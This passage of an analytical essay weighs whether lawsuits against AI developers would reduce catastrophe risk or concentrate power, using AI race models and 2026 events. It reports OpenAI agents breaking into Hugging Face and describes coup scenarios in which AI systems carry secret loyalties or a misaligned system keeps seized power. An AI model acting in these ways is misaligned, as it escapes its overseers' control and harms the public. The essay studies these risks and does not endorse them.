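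The disputes over MiniMax and Seedance concern what the models produce, so they are more relevant to injury suits than the training cases. If a chatbot from Shanghai harmed an American teenager, the family could probably sue its developer in the United States, as the studios did. But the family would have less leverage than Disney, and one award may not be worth the cost of pursuing the developer through Hong Kong.

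## What each effect would mean for safety and for concentration of power

If lawsuits left fewer frontier developers, drove out open developers or pushed training abroad, people who support the suits for safety reasons would care whether a disaster had become less likely, while people worried about concentration of power would care who controlled the technology. An effect can be good by one measure and bad by the other, most clearly when the number of frontier developers falls.

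### Why more racers can mean more risk

The usual safety argument for having few developers is that rivals in a race skip precautions to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses how careful to be, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so care slows the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

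A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. It also takes on extra risk, but only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at

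s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being careless.

The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When μ is 5, capability matters much more than dropping precautions.

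| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are at least as likely to cause a disaster as two in every comparison but one. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, and that lead is more likely to be small when there are more teams.

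AI companies probably fall between the last two rows, since they can test one another's released models but not unreleased ones. If so, fewer frontier developers would usually mean less risk.

However, the model holds enmity constant as the number of teams changes. Companies and governments might fear a rival's victory more if the winner would face almost no competition. If enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1 as the field shrank from five teams to two, the risk in the bottom row at μ = 1 would stay at 67%.

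The model also counts only the winner's precautions, but real developers that are behind can cause accidents too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which people in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. If lawsuits widened the gap between the leaders and the rest, the leaders might have more room to be careful while the others became less careful.

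### What a settlement does to a safety budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. Above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

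The result about money applies directly to lawsuits. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many companies there are. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because each company has more to spend on safety.

A large legal bill does the reverse. It would delay AGI whether the market has many companies or few. In a crowded market it could also make AGI safer, but in a market with few companies it could leave less money for safety work. If lawsuits first reduced the number of companies and then kept taking money from those that remained, they might therefore undo some of the safety they had gained. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, which lawsuits don't do.

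### Whether a few companies are easier to restrain

A regulator can inspect three companies more easily than thirty, and three can more easily negotiate an agreement with one another. Leaders of the largest developers have said they want such an agreement. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied, "I think so."

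*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares having fewer labs with a rule that binds all of them. Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

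| Arrangement | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs under one binding rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an input that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the binding rule reduces it to about 4%. In both cases, the rule reduces risk more than having fewer labs does. In the table, losing one of three labs removes 22 percentage points of risk, while binding all three removes 69.

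Gan's formula also implies that a single lab would choose the slow pace without any rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger itself. The racing argument, taken to its conclusion, therefore favours a monopoly.

Two companies might also restrain each other without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that they can do so when the danger is high enough, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. This is harder when a company can hide what its unreleased models can do, since a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. An earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that if companies are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may carry on until disaster is certain.

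Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Their conclusion differs from that of *Racing to Ruin* because companies can do different things with the information in the two models. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level once, and learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops knows that its rival will see it stop, and may then stop too. Real companies can respond to one another, so it probably helps if they can verify what the others are doing, even if knowing that a rival is close still tempts them to hurry.

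Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took a step towards coordination on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already been discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves.

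Gan points out that the accord does not limit speed. If it led all three labs in the model to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also race faster. With that same 25% share and a binding rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

Coordination among a few companies has drawbacks for everyone else. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, blamed race dynamics for increased lobbying against regulation and for standards that the giant providers set in practice. Another suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, which they would own, and use it to police one another. That could help with the shortage of AI insurance, but the members would have little reason to admit a risky newcomer, or a careful one that might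 take their customers.

### Whether size has brought care

A large company can afford a safety team, and it has more to lose in court than a company too poor to pay a judgment. The largest developers still had serious failures in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the revelation led to a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that the company puts growth ahead of safety.

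These incidents show that large companies are not always careful, but they do not show that large companies are less careful than small ones. A small developer rarely runs enough powerful agents to cause such an incident, and fewer people would notice if it did. A fair comparison would adjust the number of incidents for how much each company uses its agents and how capable they are, but nobody appears to have published one.

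The companies' promises since then are mixed evidence. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce and Goodfire will look at other parts of training. Depending on the evaluation, the groups can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

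That is more than most outsiders get, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears "much more restrictive" than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it may satisfy the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it because he thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. In ITPro's view, political pressure did force the company to act. If so, the new access is a result of public scrutiny rather than of OpenAI's size.

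The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term, and notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

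Having fewer developers could weaken outside evaluators too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use evaluators that they don't own, don't have other significant business with and don't pay according to the findings. If an evaluator publishes a result that offends one of ten developers, it can still work with the other nine. If there are only two developers, it risks losing half of its possible work.

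### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The strongest objection to having few frontier developers is that their leaders could use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI that is far more capable than today's and surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

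AI could make a coup easier. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. A leader who had replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would not need their consent.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including ones used by an army, and nobody else in the company would have to know.

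Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. They could use these systems to design weapons, hack into military robots or find gaps in a constitution, while everyone who might stop them would have only weaker AI.

Fewer frontier developers would make exclusive access more likely and secret loyalties harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues note that if one project is far ahead, nobody outside it will have the technical skill to audit its systems. Governments and armies would also depend on a single supplier, so one compromised product could affect all of them.

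They think the number of frontier projects will probably shrink because of rising costs, a head start for whoever first automates AI research, and possible government centralisation. Expensive lawsuits would add to the costs. But they also mention trends in the other direction, such as a dataset of the most expensive models to train, in which four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than 20 after that. They think a serious danger remains even with several similar companies. By their reasoning, falling from three developers to one would be much worse than falling from five to three.

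Outsiders already catch failures that a developer has missed. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and four days later OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible. Although Hugging Face was a victim rather than a competitor, the example shows why it matters that organisations outside the leading company understand the technology. Rivals also employ people who could recognise a false safety claim, and an engineer who resigns in protest could go to work for them.

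*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that combining AGI development into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but could also increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. The safety benefit itself depends on who runs the project. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under direct US government control, an incautious project could damage national security more than the status quo does.

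### Fewer open developers

Safety arguments about open developers mostly concern misuse. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards and run it without monitoring. A company that keeps its weights private can at least intervene when it detects misuse. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts a Chinese state-sponsored group was using to try to hack about 30 organisations, though a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

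How much a new open model adds to the danger depends on what attackers can already get. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained them, as a test, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. Compared with other open models, it added at most a little to what people could do in biology. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test did not cover more capable models that other companies might publish later.

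On the other hand, researchers outside the big companies need open models to study. In 2025, one team found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Another team soon reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, which a university can afford to train and analyze.

In an even better example, EleutherAI, which assembled the Pile, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and reported in August 2025 that removing text about dangerous biology from the training data made a model much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The protection survived 10,000 steps of training meant to undo it, although the model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it. Such filtering could make published models safer, and the researchers could test it only because they controlled every document in the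 training data.

The strongest open-weight models come mostly from large companies, while open data comes mainly from small groups. If copyright suits shut down only the small groups, attackers would have nearly the same models as before, but safety researchers would lose some of their best material.

Lawsuits over harm could instead lead even Meta to stop releasing its most capable models, if courts held a company responsible for what other people did with the model weights it published. That would do more to prevent misuse, but it would also take models away from the researchers and start-ups that rely on them.

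Open release also affects the race between frontier labs. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a binding rule would set. Real labs publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out the fact that published findings would reach foreign rivals. The result depends on what the frontier labs publish, so the survival of a volunteer group would not help bring it about.

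For concentration of power, a good open model limits a few companies' control over access to AI. This protection is worth most if open models stay close to the frontier. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, an open model four months behind would be of little use against the leader.

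Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most powerful systems with several independent institutions. This would give others the means to check the leading company without giving every hacker the same systems, and it would still work if no open developers were left. But the developer would have to agree or a government would have to require it, whereas nobody needs permission to use weights they have already downloaded.

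### Moving to Japan

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its training abroad to escape lawsuits. If one did, the effect on safety would depend on where it went and how much of the company moved. A developer that trained its models in Osaka but kept its headquarters in San Francisco would still be subject to American courts and regulators.

The United States would still lose some oversight. American officials have no right to enter a Japanese data centre, and a company could more easily hide an accident there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond one state's borders. The United States could ask Japan to inspect on its behalf, which is easier with an ally than with a rival.

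A move to Japan might spread power a little, because a second democratic government would gain some control over a frontier developer. But a country might hesitate to regulate a company it had worked hard to attract, much as American states came to depend on payments from the cigarette makers they had sued.

Moving also takes time, which people who want AI development to slow down might welcome. In Gan's model, delay reduces the risk because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, slower development only means more months with dangerous systems. The delay would be small if only one company moved. When one of the three labs in the model cuts its research to 10% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 68%. The company would also lose the time only once, while oversight would be weaker for as long as the training stayed abroad.

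### Losing ground to China

Legal costs could also cause American developers that stay in the United States to fall behind Chinese competitors, and American law would then govern a smaller part of the industry.

People who fear this most expect AGI to give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", which a summary of *Against racing to AGI* quotes as the clearest version of the view. On this view, even a lawsuit that makes AI products safer could be a mistake if it makes the United States lose its lead.

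*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that several independent catastrophes could follow from AI, and that winning the race would not prevent them all. For example, people could still misuse an AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted. It favors international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

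It is also unclear how Chinese developers would respond if lawsuits slowed American ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that when one company credibly commits to caution, its rivals will slow down as well. In Gan's model, the response depends on how much the winner's prize is worth compared with what every surviving lab would have anyway. Rivals slow down a little if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller. Legal costs also don't commit a company to caution, so a Chinese company might see them as an opportunity.

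The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this and lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk. The *Racing to Ruin* model, which Fudenberg and Koh say may also apply to countries, similarly implies that racing whatever the rival does makes sense only when the risk is low compared with the gains. When the risk is high, each side prefers to stop if the other does.

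Suppose a country values winning alone at 100, a joint pause at 70 and a catastrophe at 0. If its rival has paused and racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of racing is 80, so the country should race. If the chance is 40%, the expected value is 60, so it should pause too. It still needs to know that its rival has really paused, and an American lawsuit does not help it find that out.

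A strong Chinese AI industry could help keep a coup in the leading country from becoming permanent. Davidson and colleagues warn that people who staged such a coup might go on to dominate the rest of the world, but think that other states could stop them from holding power forever if they controlled only one country. Other states would be more likely to succeed if one of them were close to the frontier of AI. A strong Chinese industry would not protect people in China or the United States from their own governments, though, and China's government is already less accountable to its citizens than America's.

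### Beliefs that change the ranking

People who agree about all these effects could still disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose, to use invented figures, that going from five frontier developers to two cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% but raises the chance that a small group seizes power from 2% to 5%. Having two developers is then better only if a catastrophe is more than one and a half times as bad as a seizure of power. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would kill everyone, while a dictatorship would eventually fall, would choose two developers, but someone who expects AI to keep a dictator in power forever might choose five.

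The two dangers may also be linked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the job, making it easy for a misaligned system to keep the power for itself. If a misaligned system did this in one of every three seizures, one of the three extra points in the example would become a catastrophe. Having two developers would then be better only if a catastrophe were more than twice as bad as a successful human seizure. Anyone persuaded by this argument has less reason to accept concentrated power for the sake of safety.

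A lawsuit's effect on concentration of power also depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, several companies can stay close, and a lawsuit that eliminates one of them removes a useful check on the others. If the first company to automate its research leaves everyone else behind within months, a lawsuit would have little effect on how concentrated power became, though it might change which company that was.

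People also disagree about whether rules can restrain several companies at once. Those who doubt it will see having fewer companies as the only way to slow the race and will have to accept the resulting concentration of power, while others may prefer to keep five developers under one rule. Lawsuits over harm could be part of such a rule, since they give each company a reason to be careful even if its rivals aren't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability among the things that can stop competition from making AI less safe. But no company could pay for the largest disasters, so the rule for those would have to come from somewhere other than the courts.
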